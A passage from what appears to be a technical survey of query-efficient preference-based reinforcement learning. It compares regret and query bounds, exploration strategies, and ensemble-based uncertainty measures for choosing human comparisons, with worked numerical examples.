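- The counting argument requires every compared pair to have a norm above Γ, which can fail because APPO redraws a response before it asks. The argument holds if the agent compares the original pair instead, and a regret of order d²/Δ then follows as well.
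- The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. In the remaining runs the agent may settle on a wrong action for good, so for a fixed δ the expected regret can still grow in proportion to T. Sekhari and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem, its queries must grow at least as fast as ln T. Setting δ to 1/T in APPO brings ln T back into the query count.

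### The number of actions

AURORA's bounds grow quickly with the number of actions A. While it draws pairs at random, its chance of drawing the most informative one can be as low as 1/A², so it may take A² queries to make one that the eluder dimension can count. With d = 5 and Δ = 0.1, and with the radius, constants and logarithms ignored, the query bounds are:

| Actions | AURORA | AURORA in long runs | APPO |
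|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 2.5 million | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 2.5 billion | 5 million | 2,500 |

For linear rewards, the radius β grows in proportion to d, so the β³ in AURORA's general bound contributes another factor of d³, which makes the difference larger. However, AURORA also works for nonlinear reward classes and does not need the value of Δ.

APPO still depends weakly on A, because its proof contains a term with √(ln A) that the stated bound hides. This factor is small even for a language model. If a response has 100 tokens and each can take 50,000 values, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, which would make a bound proportional to A³ meaningless, but √(ln A) is only about 33.

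### Near-tied contexts

A uniform gap is a strong assumption for a language model, since some prompts will have two almost equally good responses. Sekhari and colleagues also analyse AURORA without it. Let T_ε be the number of rounds in which the best action leads by ε or less. The following bounds hold for every ε, so the most favourable one applies:

Regret ≤ T_ε·β + A²β²d/ε

Queries ≤ T_ε²·β/A + A³β³d²/ε²

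The second bound grows with the square of T_ε, so it is sensitive to the number of near ties. If 1% of a million contexts are near-tied, T_ε² is 100 million, and the bound exceeds the one million comparisons made by querying in every round. Ignoring β and A, the bound is useful at this length only if fewer than one in a thousand contexts are near-tied, and that fraction must be smaller in longer runs.

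The bounds therefore depend heavily on how quickly near ties become rarer as ε shrinks. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, T_ε is εT, and no choice of ε gives a query bound below order T. If T_ε is ε²T, the best choice is ε = T^(−1/3). For a million rounds, this gives about 10,000 queries and a regret of about 100, again ignoring the other factors.

A trigger based on the width handles near ties better. If the agent skips a query whenever the actions that might be best differ by less than ε, a wrong choice adds less than ε to the regret and can only happen in a context with a near tie. Skipping then adds at most ε·T_ε to the regret, not εT. With evenly spread gaps and ε = 0.032, the bound is about 1,000 over a million rounds instead of about 32,000. AURORA could use such a rule as a second test before each query, but this would add one more parameter to set.

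### Newer bounds

Most newer results, including Ben Yahmed and colleagues' bound for GINOP, reduce the regret of agents that query in every round. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a regret of order √(κd³T) for an algorithm that, like PR-LSVI, explores by random draws. Their bound has a factor of d^(3/2) where PR-LSVI's √T term has d³, which is about 11 instead of 125 when d = 5. The algorithm uses an existing reinforcement learning method to find a policy for each draw, so the environment doesn't have to be linear.

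Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, get a regret of order ln T without any gap, by changing what counts as regret. When developers train language models, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model. With a penalty of strength 1/η, the best policy gives response a to prompt x a probability proportional to

π₀(a|x)·exp(η·r(x, a))

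where π₀ is the reference model. This policy never commits to a single response, so a small error in the reward only shifts its probabilities slightly. An error of ε costs on the order of ηε², whereas without the penalty it can flip the agent's choice and cost ε. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already reached logarithmic regret for this objective with optimistic estimates. Wu and colleagues show that the agent can simply follow its current best estimate, and that this works even when people's preferences don't fit any reward function.

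Wu and colleagues' bound includes a factor of e^η, which is 2.7 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 10, so the advantage disappears as the penalty weakens. Their algorithm queries in every round. But if an error of ε adds ε² to the loss instead of ε, skipping queries should also add much less. With ε = T^(−1/4) and a million rounds, 1,000 queries would go with a loss of about 1,000 from skipped queries, compared with 31,600 in the table for PR-LSVI. This is a conjecture, because Wu and colleagues do not analyse a query trigger.

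## How the exploration strategy changes the number of comparisons

P2R's query bound holds for any order in which the learner submits trajectories, because the eluder dimension assumes the worst order. The number of queries the learner actually makes depends on its exploration strategy, which determines which trajectories it tries and when.

### One class, three orders

Suppose there are eight trajectories and nine candidate reward functions, r₁ to r₉. Candidate r_k gives trajectory i a reward of 1 if i is at least k, and 0 otherwise. So r₁ rewards every trajectory, r₈ rewards only trajectory 8, and r₉ rewards none. The true reward function is r₉. To keep the count simple, assume each query reveals one trajectory's reward exactly.

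A reward of 0 for trajectory i rules out r₁ to r_i, since all of these give it a 1. The order then makes a large difference:

| Order of trajectories | Candidates left after each query | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, … 8 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8 |
| 4, 6, 7, 8 (start in the middle and halve) | 5, 3, 2, 1 | 4 |
| 8 first | 1 | 1 |

The eluder dimension of this class is 8. In the first order, r_i and r₉ agree on every trajectory before i and disagree on i, so the earlier labels do not determine the label for i. The worst-case bound equals the number of comparisons needed in the first order and is eight times the number needed in the third.

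Starting at 8 is not a good rule in general. If r₁ were the true reward function, an agent that started at 8 and worked down would need eight queries, while one that started at 1 would need only one. Halving takes at most four queries, whichever candidate is true.

Finding a best trajectory would require no queries here, because trajectory 8 is at least as good as any other under all nine candidates. The counts in the table apply to a learner that needs an accurate reward for every trajectory it submits, as the learner in P2R does.

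### How much error the learner tolerates

The number of comparisons also depends on how accurate the learner needs its rewards to be. Wang and colleagues call a learner g-robust if it still finds an ε-optimal policy in the same number of episodes when each reward it receives is off by up to g. P2R's query bound is proportional to 1/g², so it is four times as large for a learner that tolerates half the error.

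They give the tolerance of three optimistic algorithms: UCBVI-BF, OMLE, and GOLF, which keeps a confidence set of value functions. D is the Bellman-eluder dimension, which measures how hard the value functions are to learn, and d is the eluder dimension of the rewards. The last column below uses H = 10, ε = 0.5, D = d = 20, and a sample complexity C of 160,000 episodes.

| Learner | Tolerated error g, without constants | 1/g² |
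|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF | ε/H | 400 |
| GOLF | ε/(H√D) | 8,000 |
| OMLE | ε/√d | 80 |
| Any learner, after the generic conversion | 1/C | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |

OMLE has the largest tolerance, g = 0.11, but this applies to the reward of a whole trajectory, while the other two apply to a single step. Divided over ten steps, it is 0.011 per step, the same as GOLF's. Rewards also differ more between whole trajectories than between single steps, so the factor 1/α² in the query bound is far larger for OMLE.

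The √d in OMLE's tolerance comes from its optimism. OMLE keeps every reward function that is within g of each label, and acts optimally for the one with the highest achievable return. After T labels, such a function can have a total squared error of order Tg². An optimistic agent's regret is of order √(dTβ), where β is the total squared error allowed in the set, and substituting Tg² for β gives gT√d. The agent therefore loses about g√d per round, and keeping this below ε requires g to be at most about ε/√d.

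The last row of the table covers the conversion that replaces each reward with a random payoff of plus or minus 2H. An error of g in a reward changes the probability of either payoff by a factor of at most 1 + g/H. Over C episodes these factors multiply to at most e^(Cg/H), which is below e if g is 1/C. Any outcome, including failure, that has probability δ under the true rewards therefore has probability below 3δ under the inaccurate ones. The argument works for any learner because it depends only on how many rewards the learner sees.

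With g = 1/C, however, the query bound grows with C². Wang and colleagues' claim that P2R's query count does not scale with the learner's sample complexity therefore holds only for learners that have a better tolerance of their own. After the conversion, a learner that needs ten times as many episodes because it explores inefficiently has a query bound 100 times as high. Halving ε quadruples C for an algorithm like UCBVI-BF, so it multiplies the query bound by 16 instead of 4. In the example, using the conversion instead of UCBVI-BF's own tolerance raises the bound by a factor of 64 million.

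### What each strategy submits

An optimistic agent keeps trying a trajectory only as long as its highest plausible reward exceeds that of the alternatives. It therefore stops asking about trajectories that are certainly poor, even if it does not know how poor. Optimism does not rank the trajectories that might be best. In the example above, r₁ to r₈ all allow a reward of 1, so the agent could start with any of the eight trajectories and might make one to eight queries, depending on how it breaks ties.

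Suppose an agent using posterior sampling draws one of the remaining candidates that reward at least one trajectory, each with equal probability, and runs the first trajectory that candidate rewards. The average number of queries is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8, or about 2.7. PR-LSVI, Wu and Sun's algorithm for linear rewards, combines random sampling with some optimism. It adds random noise to both the learned reward and its estimates of future reward. Where a step is so unfamiliar that the noisy estimate could be absurdly large, it uses the highest possible future reward instead.

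A greedy agent runs whichever trajectory looks best under its current estimate. It can make very few queries, possibly because it tries very few trajectories. In the example, it might run trajectory 1, find that it is worth 0, adopt r₉ as its estimate and repeat trajectory 1 forever. That takes one query and does no harm. But if the true reward were r₈, the agent would make the same single query and never find the only trajectory worth more than 0. A low query count is therefore an advantage only if the policy is also good.

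Random exploration seems to work reasonably well in practice. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues combine it with batches of carefully chosen comparisons and report that a small number of queries gives results competitive with reinforcement learning on visible rewards.

### Exploring before asking

An agent can also explore without any reward and ask for comparisons of what it has found. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, use reward-free exploration in PEPS (Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search), though they mix exploring with asking. PEPS works backwards from the last step of the episode:

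1. For each state at this step, invent a reward that pays 1 for reaching the state and 0 for everything else. Let an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learn to get there.
2. On arrival, try one action and then follow the best policy found so far for the later steps. On the next arrival, try a different action.
3. Ask the oracle which of the two partial trajectories is better. Repeat with other actions until one of them is clearly best.
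4. Once every state at this step has a best action, move to the step before.

Xu and colleagues count steps in the environment and comparisons separately. They also analyse PPS, a version for agents with a simulator that can start from any state. The following table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its bounds for PEPS come from a review, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The numbers are for S = 100 states, A = 4 actions, H = 10 steps and ε = 0.1, with policy values scaled to between 0 and 1.

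| | Steps in the environment | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | HSA/ε² = 400,000 | SA/ε² = 40,000 |
| PPS, with a simulator | H³SA/ε² = 40 million | H²SA/ε² = 4 million |
| PEPS | H²S²A/ε² + H³S⁴A/ε = 4 × 10¹² | HS²A/ε² = 40 million |

Without the simulator, the bound on comparisons rises by a factor of ten and the bound on steps by a factor of 100,000. PEPS must learn a separate way to reach each state, including states that no good policy would visit. BSAD, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, also works backwards and tries to visit all states evenly. BSAD moves on as soon as the best actions are clear, whereas PEPS sets the length of its exploration in advance.

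*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) separates the two stages completely. Its algorithm for linear rewards, REGIME, first learns a model of the environment. It then picks the two policies whose average features differ most in the ellipsoidal norm, which gives more weight to directions that earlier pairs have not covered. It adds this difference to the matrix Σ and repeats until it has N pairs of policies. After choosing all N pairs, it runs the policies and sends the resulting pairs of trajectories to people, who can answer in parallel. Finally, it fits the reward and computes a policy.

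REGIME can plan every comparison in advance because the answers don't affect Σ. With d features per step, the number of comparisons it needs is of order

κ²B²R⁴H⁵d²/ε²

where B bounds the weights and R the features. Nothing in this formula depends on how hard the environment is to learn, whereas P-OMLE's query bound has a term for that. The trajectories are also reusable. A company that sells delivery robots could collect them once and ask each owner about the same pairs.

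Because of this independence, REGIME never skips a query and cannot stop querying about vases once the answers show that the robot should avoid them. Fixing the queries in advance can also waste comparisons for classes without linear structure. In the eight-trajectory example, r_i and r_{i+1} differ only on trajectory i, so a single batch has to contain all eight trajectories. An agent that collected the eight first and then queried them one at a time could use halving and would need at most four queries. REGIME's search for the most informative pair of policies is also intractable, like that of Pacchiano and colleagues.

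### What to compare a trajectory with

P2R compares every trajectory with τ₀. This puts all the labels on one scale, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs, and requires only one extra episode. But the comparisons provide little information once the agent is much better than τ₀.

Christiano and colleagues drew both trajectories from the agent's current policy. Wu and Sun point out that these trajectories become more similar as the policy converges. If neither the policy nor the environment is random, the two trajectories are identical and the labeler's choice between them is random.

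PR-LSVI compares the latest policy with the previous round's. Each is the best policy for a different random draw of the weights, so the two tend to differ where the agent is still uncertain. Take the hasty trajectory (four parcels and a broken vase) and the careful one (two parcels and no broken vase) from earlier. Suppose the estimate is that a parcel is worth 1 and a broken vase is worth −3, Σ is diag(101, 1), and the draws have σ = 1. The hasty trajectory is worse by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.02, so it comes out better in about 16% of draws. Two successive policies therefore disagree about 27% of the time, and each disagreement gives a comparison that is informative about vases. These comparisons become rare as the agent grows more certain about vases. When the vase entry of Σ has grown to 25, the standard deviation is 0.28 and successive policies disagree in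 about one round in 2,500.

Comparing each new policy with the previous one also keeps the regret low, since both policies in a round count towards it. A fixed comparison policy that earns 3 less reward than the best policy would add 3 to the regret in every round, however much the agent learned. With the previous policy, the total regret is about twice that of the agent's own policies.

Comparing two optimistic policies can be much less informative. Suppose the delivery robot has discovered that it can water plants but does not know whether its owner cares. An optimistic robot assumes that the owner does, and waters the plants on every trip. If both trajectories in a comparison include watering, the value of watering cancels out and the robot learns nothing about it from the answer, so it could keep watering plants for a very long time. The value of watering cannot cancel out when each trajectory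 is compared with a fixed reference that includes no watering, as in P-OMLE.

In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) find that existing optimistic algorithms for RLHF tend to collect comparisons that do not reduce the most important uncertainties about reward differences. They prove that regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds for an exponentially long time. Their method directs queries to the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. In a bandit setting, its regret over T rounds is of order T^((c+1)/(c+2)), where c is a positive parameter that balances reward against drift from the original distribution. With c = 1 and a million rounds, this is 10,000, ignoring other factors.

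### Seeking out disagreement

The strategies so far explore in order to find reward, and disagreement between reward functions only decides whether to ask. An agent can also go looking for disagreement. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced an early method of this kind, RUNE. It trains an ensemble, which is a group of reward models fitted to the same answers, and gives the agent a bonus for actions on which the models disagree:

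score = average predicted reward + λ · disagreement

In the eight-trajectory example, an agent that chose trajectories only by disagreement would start at trajectory 4 or 5, where the nine candidates split most evenly, roughly halving the set. Adding the predicted reward makes the agent favour higher-numbered trajectories. If λ is 1 and disagreement is the standard deviation, trajectory 4 scores 0.94 and trajectory 8 scores 1.20, so the agent starts with 8 and needs one query. In its evaluation, RUNE made better use of both episodes and feedback than other exploration bonuses did.

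An experiment on feedback efficiency can fix the number of queries and compare how well the agents perform, or it can fix a level of performance and count the queries needed to reach it. The first kind doesn't establish how many queries a method saves, because the same small lead in performance could correspond to many queries if performance rises slowly with the number of queries, or hardly any if it rises steeply.

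The evidence for *UBP2* is of the first type. This method plans with a learned model of the environment. It scores each imagined trajectory by its predicted reward plus bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the value of the final state. It takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again. To choose queries, it ranks pairs from all the data it has collected and favours those with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. When the feedback budget runs out, it stops exploring this way and follows its learned policy.

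The experiments used a simulated oracle and ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard collection. Averaged over a million steps of training, UBP2 had a success rate of 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. This average is higher for an agent that learns sooner, even if it ends at the same level. A version of UBP2 that planned greedily, without bonuses or UBP2's special choice of pairs, reached 62.6%. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, the greedy version succeeded 1.1% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the full method.

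Removing one part at a time gives a less flattering picture of reward disagreement as a guide to exploration:

| Version of UBP2 | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| Without the bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without the bonus for value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Without the bonus for uncertainty about the environment | 69.8% |
| Without its special choice of pairs | 69.3% |

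In this test, the bonus for reward uncertainty, RUNE's central idea, added almost nothing once the other parts were in place. Exploring the environment and choosing good pairs mattered about ten times as much. With only five runs per version, the smaller differences could easily be chance. Choosing pairs by how close the forecast was to 50%, which mixes ignorance with noise, did especially badly, with a success rate of 0.1% on a door-opening task. The theory behind UBP2 bounds its regret in terms of the number of episodes but does not bound the number of queries.

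*SENIOR* (2025) instead draws the agent towards states like those that people have preferred so far. It also chooses pairs of clips with clearly different movements, which people can easily tell apart. This could reduce noise in the answers as well as the number of questions. None of the bounds above account for this reduction in noise, because they treat the oracle's noise as fixed by the reward difference.

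### Asking about existing data

Sometimes an agent has a collection of past trajectories and cannot safely gather more. Exploration then consists entirely of choosing what to ask. *OPRIDE* trains several reward models on the answers so far and computes a value function V for each. It then searches the data for the pair of trajectories that maximises

|(V_i(τ₁) − V_j(τ₁)) − (V_i(τ₂) − V_j(τ₂))|

for some two members i and j of the ensemble. This is the width again, with values in place of rewards, so that disagreements about things no good policy would do count for less.

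Every method in the main comparison had a budget of ten queries per task. On ten Meta-World tasks, OPRIDE's average score was 65.3, compared with 57.0 for IDRL, the method of Lindner and colleagues that compares possibly optimal policies, and 30.4 for OPRL, which chooses pairs by disagreement about rewards. On six maze tasks, the three scores were 56.8, 52.8 and 27.1. The experiments also varied the budget on some tasks, where the other methods often needed several times as many queries to match OPRIDE.

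Another test changed only how OPRIDE chose its questions. Over seven tasks, the average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen by reward disagreement, and 83 with OPRIDE's own method. Two of the tasks account for about two thirds of OPRIDE's lead over random questions, but its method did at least as well as random questions on the other five.

Some of these scores depend little on the answers. When the researchers set every reward to zero and trained the agent on the same data, it still scored 57.5 on a pushing task, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE, because the data already contained enough good behaviour to imitate. On a sweeping task, the agent scored 29.0 with zero rewards and OPRIDE scored 78.5, so the ten answers clearly helped.

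Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do count queries to a fixed target. Their method, Sim-OPRL, learns a model of the environment from the existing data and asks about simulated trajectories. It finds a good policy for each plausible reward function, picks the two policies whose comparison has the most uncertain outcome, and simulates a trajectory from each. It is optimistic about rewards but pessimistic about the environment, so it avoids situations that the data do not cover. The table gives the average number of comparisons that each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100:

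| Task | Random pairs from the data | Most uncertain pairs from the data | Sim-OPRL | Method with access to the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | Target not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs helped in every task here, whereas choosing by reward disagreement did no better than random in the OPRIDE test. The size of the budget may explain this, since after fewer than ten answers the differences between reward models may mostly reflect how their training started. Both studies indicate that it is better to ask about policies that might be optimal, which Lindner and colleagues also found for agents that can explore freely.

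The last column shows how much a poor model of the environment increases the number of comparisons needed. Pace and colleagues derive a number of order 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε is the target loss and ε_T is the loss that would remain even if the agent knew the true reward, because its model is imperfect. With a target of 20 points, an agent that loses 15 points because of its model needs four times as many comparisons as one that loses 10. Running some episodes in the real environment to improve the model, if that is safe, can therefore replace some comparisons.

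People may find simulated trajectories hard to judge, a problem that Wang and colleagues avoid by allowing only real ones. Pace and colleagues see an advantage to simulation in medicine, where doctors could compare simulated patients without access to confidential records. Whether doctors would judge these patients as reliably as real ones is a separate question from how many comparisons the algorithm needs.

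Like OPRIDE, UBP2 and Sim-OPRL have no query trigger, so their results leave open how many questions an agent could safely skip.

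## Ensembles of reward models as approximate confidence sets

An agent can compute the width of its confidence set from a formula when rewards are linear, but no such formula exists for neural networks, and a flexible network can fit a few hundred answers in infinitely many ways. Most systems with neural reward models therefore train an ensemble of a few networks on the same answers and estimate the width from their disagreement.

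### Making the members differ

An ensemble is useful only if its members differ where the preference answers don't determine the reward. The simplest way to make them differ is to start training each one from different random weights. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that different random seeds were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions.

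The networks in an ensemble can also differ because they are trained on different data. Christiano and colleagues trained each of three networks on its own sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the full dataset. Each sample therefore repeats some comparisons and omits about 37% of the dataset. To limit overfitting, they adjusted a penalty on large weights until each network's loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times its training loss.

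The usual penalty on large weights can hide an ensemble's uncertainty about features that the data don't cover. Suppose the delivery robot's ensemble is trained on 100 comparisons between trajectories that differ by one parcel. The answers contain no information about vases, so in a linear model the penalty pulls every member's vase weight to zero, and the ensemble shows no uncertainty about vases. A third method avoids this by penalising each member's distance from its own random starting weights, so the vase weights stay as different as they were at the start.

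With a linear reward, numerical labels and a least-squares fit, one can check how good the resulting spread is. Let the starting weights and the noise in the labels both have variance 1, and give the penalty a weight of 1. A member's parcel weight after training is

(100 · average label + starting weight) / 101

The starting weights alone give this a standard deviation of 1/101, or about 0.01, which is too small because it ignores the noise in the labels. If each member also trains on labels with its own added noise of variance 1, the standard deviation becomes √101/101, or 0.0995. For vases it is 1. These two standard deviations match the proportions of the ellipsoid in the earlier parcel example exactly. Resampling the data has about the same effect as adding noise. The match is not exact for neural networks, but the example shows why combining the methods can help.

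### What an ensemble lacks

Like the functions in a confidence set, the members of an ensemble fit the observed comparisons and may differ elsewhere. But an ensemble has no radius that limits the risk of excluding the true reward function. Training produces only functions that fit about as well as possible, so the ensemble leaves out functions that fit slightly worse but could still be the true reward.

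A small ensemble also covers the possible reward functions poorly. Suppose, optimistically, that the M members are independent draws from the correct posterior. The true reward function then behaves like one more draw. For any given pair, the true reward difference is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1 values, so it lies outside the range of the members' values with probability 2/(M + 1). This probability is 50% for three members, 33% for five, and 5% for 39.

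Few systems use that many members, since each must be trained separately. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested RUNE, which gives the agent a bonus for disagreement among members, and found similar results with three, five and seven members. The test measured how fast the agent learned, not how often the true reward fell within the ensemble's spread.

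### Measures of disagreement

Suppose three members give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that a person will prefer the first of two trajectories. There are several ways to turn these into one number:

- The variance of the predictions is the average squared distance from their mean of 0.6, which is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06.
- The interval length is the highest prediction minus the lowest, or 0.6.
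- The information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, and for a probability p it is −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p). Here the gain is 0.673 − 0.536 = 0.137 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.
- Vote entropy counts only which answer each member considers most likely. If ten members can choose between "first", "second" and "about equal" and split 5, 3 and 2, it is −(0.5·ln 0.5 + 0.3·ln 0.3 + 0.2·ln 0.2) = 1.03 nats. The maximum for three options is 1.10.

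The table shows these measures for three pairs, where the vote has only two options. The last column is the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when the average is 50%.

| Predictions | Variance | Interval length | Information gain | Vote entropy | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.60 | 0.137 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.027 | 0.40 | 0.079 | 0 | 0.56 |
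| 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

All three members predict that the third pair is a near-tie. Asking about it would be a waste, because an answer can only favour one member over another if they gave it different probabilities. For the first pair, an answer of "first" triples the credibility of the member that predicted 0.9 relative to the one that predicted 0.3. For the near-tie, either answer changes the members' relative credibility by at most about 4%. The variance, the interval length and the information gain are all correctly close to zero. But the vote entropy is as high as for the first pair, and the entropy of the average is even higher. Letting members vote "about equal" would fix the vote entropy, since all three would then choose that option.

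Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for choosing comparisons, describe the same problem with volume removal, an older criterion that favours questions whose possible answers are all equally likely. For a comparison, the criterion comes to 2p(1 − p), where p is the average prediction. Comparing a trajectory with itself gives p = 1/2, and so gets the highest possible score. In practice, volume removal often picks very similar trajectories, while information gain leads to questions that are informative and easier to answer.

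All these measures use probabilities, whereas the width in P2R is a difference in reward. For linear rewards with normally distributed draws, the average disagreement about rewards is proportional to the width, but disagreement about probabilities can be far smaller. If one ensemble member scores a trajectory 5 higher than the alternative and another scores it 9 higher, they differ by 4 in reward but by less than 0.01 in probability. The pair should rank low because comparing the two trajectories would provide almost no information. But if the learner needs an accurate reward, small disagreement about probabilities does not show that it has one.

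### Ranking pairs or triggering queries

Most deep learning systems use disagreement within the ensemble to decide which pairs a person sees, but not how many. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent the 10% with the highest variance to a person. They set the number of queries in advance with a schedule, in which the query rate roughly halved each time the number of training steps doubled.

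Suppose an agent has 100 candidate pairs in each of two sessions, and 60 have a variance above 0.02 in the first session but only 3 do in the second. If the agent ranks the pairs and asks about the ten with the highest variance, it asks ten questions in each session. If it instead asks about every pair with a variance above 0.02, it asks 60 questions in the first session and 3 in the second. Ranking therefore leaves 50 useful questions unasked in the first session and adds 7 of little use in the second.

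Ranking has practical advantages, though. People can plan their work around a fixed number of questions, and the agent needs only the order of the pairs. A trigger needs a threshold, which a theorem provides for P2R but not for an ensemble. An ensemble's variance depends on network size, the penalty and training length, so a threshold that works for one task may fail for another.

### Early tests

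Christiano and colleagues compared choosing pairs by the ensemble's variance with choosing them at random, using an artificial oracle that always preferred the clip with the higher reward. They averaged results over five runs with 700 labels for the simulated robot tasks, and over three runs with 5,500 labels for the Atari games. In some tasks, choosing pairs by variance made the agent perform worse. They called their method a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose pairs by the expected value of the information.

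The next major comparison, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), was more favourable. It is a benchmark with six simulated teachers. One always answers correctly, and the others each have a single flaw, such as making mistakes 10% of the time or giving more weight to the end of a clip. The study mainly tested ways to choose pairs on a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs per method. The agent learned with PEBBLE, an algorithm that first explores for variety and later relabels all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. Choosing pairs by ensemble variance or by entropy worked better than choosing at random, but spreading the pairs as widely as possible did not.

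Entropy did well even though it combines uncertainty from what the model hasn't learned with uncertainty from noise in the answers. A likely reason is that four of the six teachers answer without any randomness. With such a teacher, a prediction near 50% usually means the model has more to learn. The benchmark therefore can't show much of the benefit of separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Separating them should matter more with real people.

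One teacher could also call two clips equally good. When the agent chose pairs by uncertainty, the teacher gave this answer more often, but the agent still learned more. An answer of "equally good" is much more informative than a random choice between the clips, because a single such answer shows that the difference is small. A near-tie can therefore be worth asking about if the ensemble members disagree about it and the person can call it a tie.

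Lee, Smith and colleagues also varied the timing of the questions while keeping the total number fixed. Doubling or halving the number of early questions made little difference in most tasks. None of these schedules depended on disagreement between the reward models.

### DUO: letting the number of questions vary

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, come closer to a trigger. Their method chooses questions in four steps:

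1. Draw past trajectories, favouring those that the current policy would be likely to produce, and cut them into pairs of segments.
2. Drop every pair for which all three members of the ensemble prefer the same segment.
3. Rank the remaining pairs by interval length and keep the highest.
4. Group similar pairs into clusters, and ask about one pair from each.

The number of questions depends on the number of clusters, so it varies between sessions. Like AURORA's test, the second step ignores uncertainty about the size of a difference when its direction seems clear. In the table above, it would drop the pair with predictions of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. The near-tie would pass the second step but come last in the third.

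Unanimity among three members is weak evidence. If the answers so far gave no indication of which segment is better, three independent members would still all pick the same one 25% of the time. With five members, this falls to about 6%.

The fourth step deals with nearly identical pairs, which may fill most of the top of the ranking. An ensemble changes only when it trains on an actual answer, so until then it rates all of these pairs as equally valuable. An ellipsoid avoids this problem because an agent can update Σ before anyone answers.

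Feng and colleagues compared DUO with five other methods on seven simulated tasks, with five runs each. On most tasks every method used its whole query budget, and DUO usually performed best. On the door-opening task, all methods reached about the same success rate, but DUO needed only about 2,760 queries, while the others used nearly their full budget. The paper gives that budget as 5,000 in one place and 4,000 in another, so DUO saved about 45% or 31% of it.

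Part of DUO's lead elsewhere comes from using fewer questions per session, which spreads them over more of the training. When Feng and colleagues spread out the other methods' questions in the same way on the four-legged robot, those methods all improved, though DUO stayed ahead. They also had one person teach the robot to stand and wave a hind leg, giving 150 answers per method. The agent trained with DUO succeeded in all ten tests, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand up.

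### An ensemble for acrobatic flight

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), uses five reward models and 1,000 comparisons, a number fixed in advance. Half of the compared pairs are random, and the other half are those on which the most models differ from the majority prediction. Five models can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so this criterion distinguishes three levels of disagreement.

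REC also changes the link function. It treats the reward of a trajectory as normally distributed, with the ensemble's mean m and standard deviation s, and predicts

P(first preferred) = Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise in the answers thus comes from the disagreement between members. If they all agreed, REC would predict every answer with certainty, even for a near-tie. To prevent this, an extra penalty keeps the average standard deviation per step close to 0.05. The spread then no longer reflects only what the answers leave open, and it need not shrink as answers accumulate. This makes it unsuitable for a trigger with a fixed threshold, although it can still rank pairs.

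Before each round of training, REC resets the member that predicts the newest answers worst. This resembles the way a confidence set discards functions that no longer fit, except that REC always resets one member, however well it fits. The table gives the best score for each version on the looping task, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a hand-written reward | 432 | 191 |
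| Standard learning from preferences | 239 | 158 |
| With the new link function | 281 | 187 |
| With a bonus for disagreement as well | 154 | 174 |
| With resetting as well (full REC) | 382 | 81 |

REC reached 88% of the score the drone achieved with the hand-written reward, compared with 55% for the standard method. But with three runs per version, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. Merk and colleagues attribute the largest individual gains to the link function and the bonus, but on this task the score fell when they added the bonus. They also didn't test whether choosing pairs by disagreement reduced the number of questions needed.

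A person also answered 1,000 comparisons, and the resulting policy flew the loops on a real drone. The person's choices matched the hand-written reward only 60.7% of the time. This calls for caution about all the results above that rely on simulated teachers, whose answers are computed from a hand-written reward and may differ a good deal from a person's.

### Bayesian alternatives

An agent can also estimate uncertainty with a single network, for example by using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Running the same pair through the network several times gives several predictions, which the agent uses in place of the predictions of separate ensemble members.

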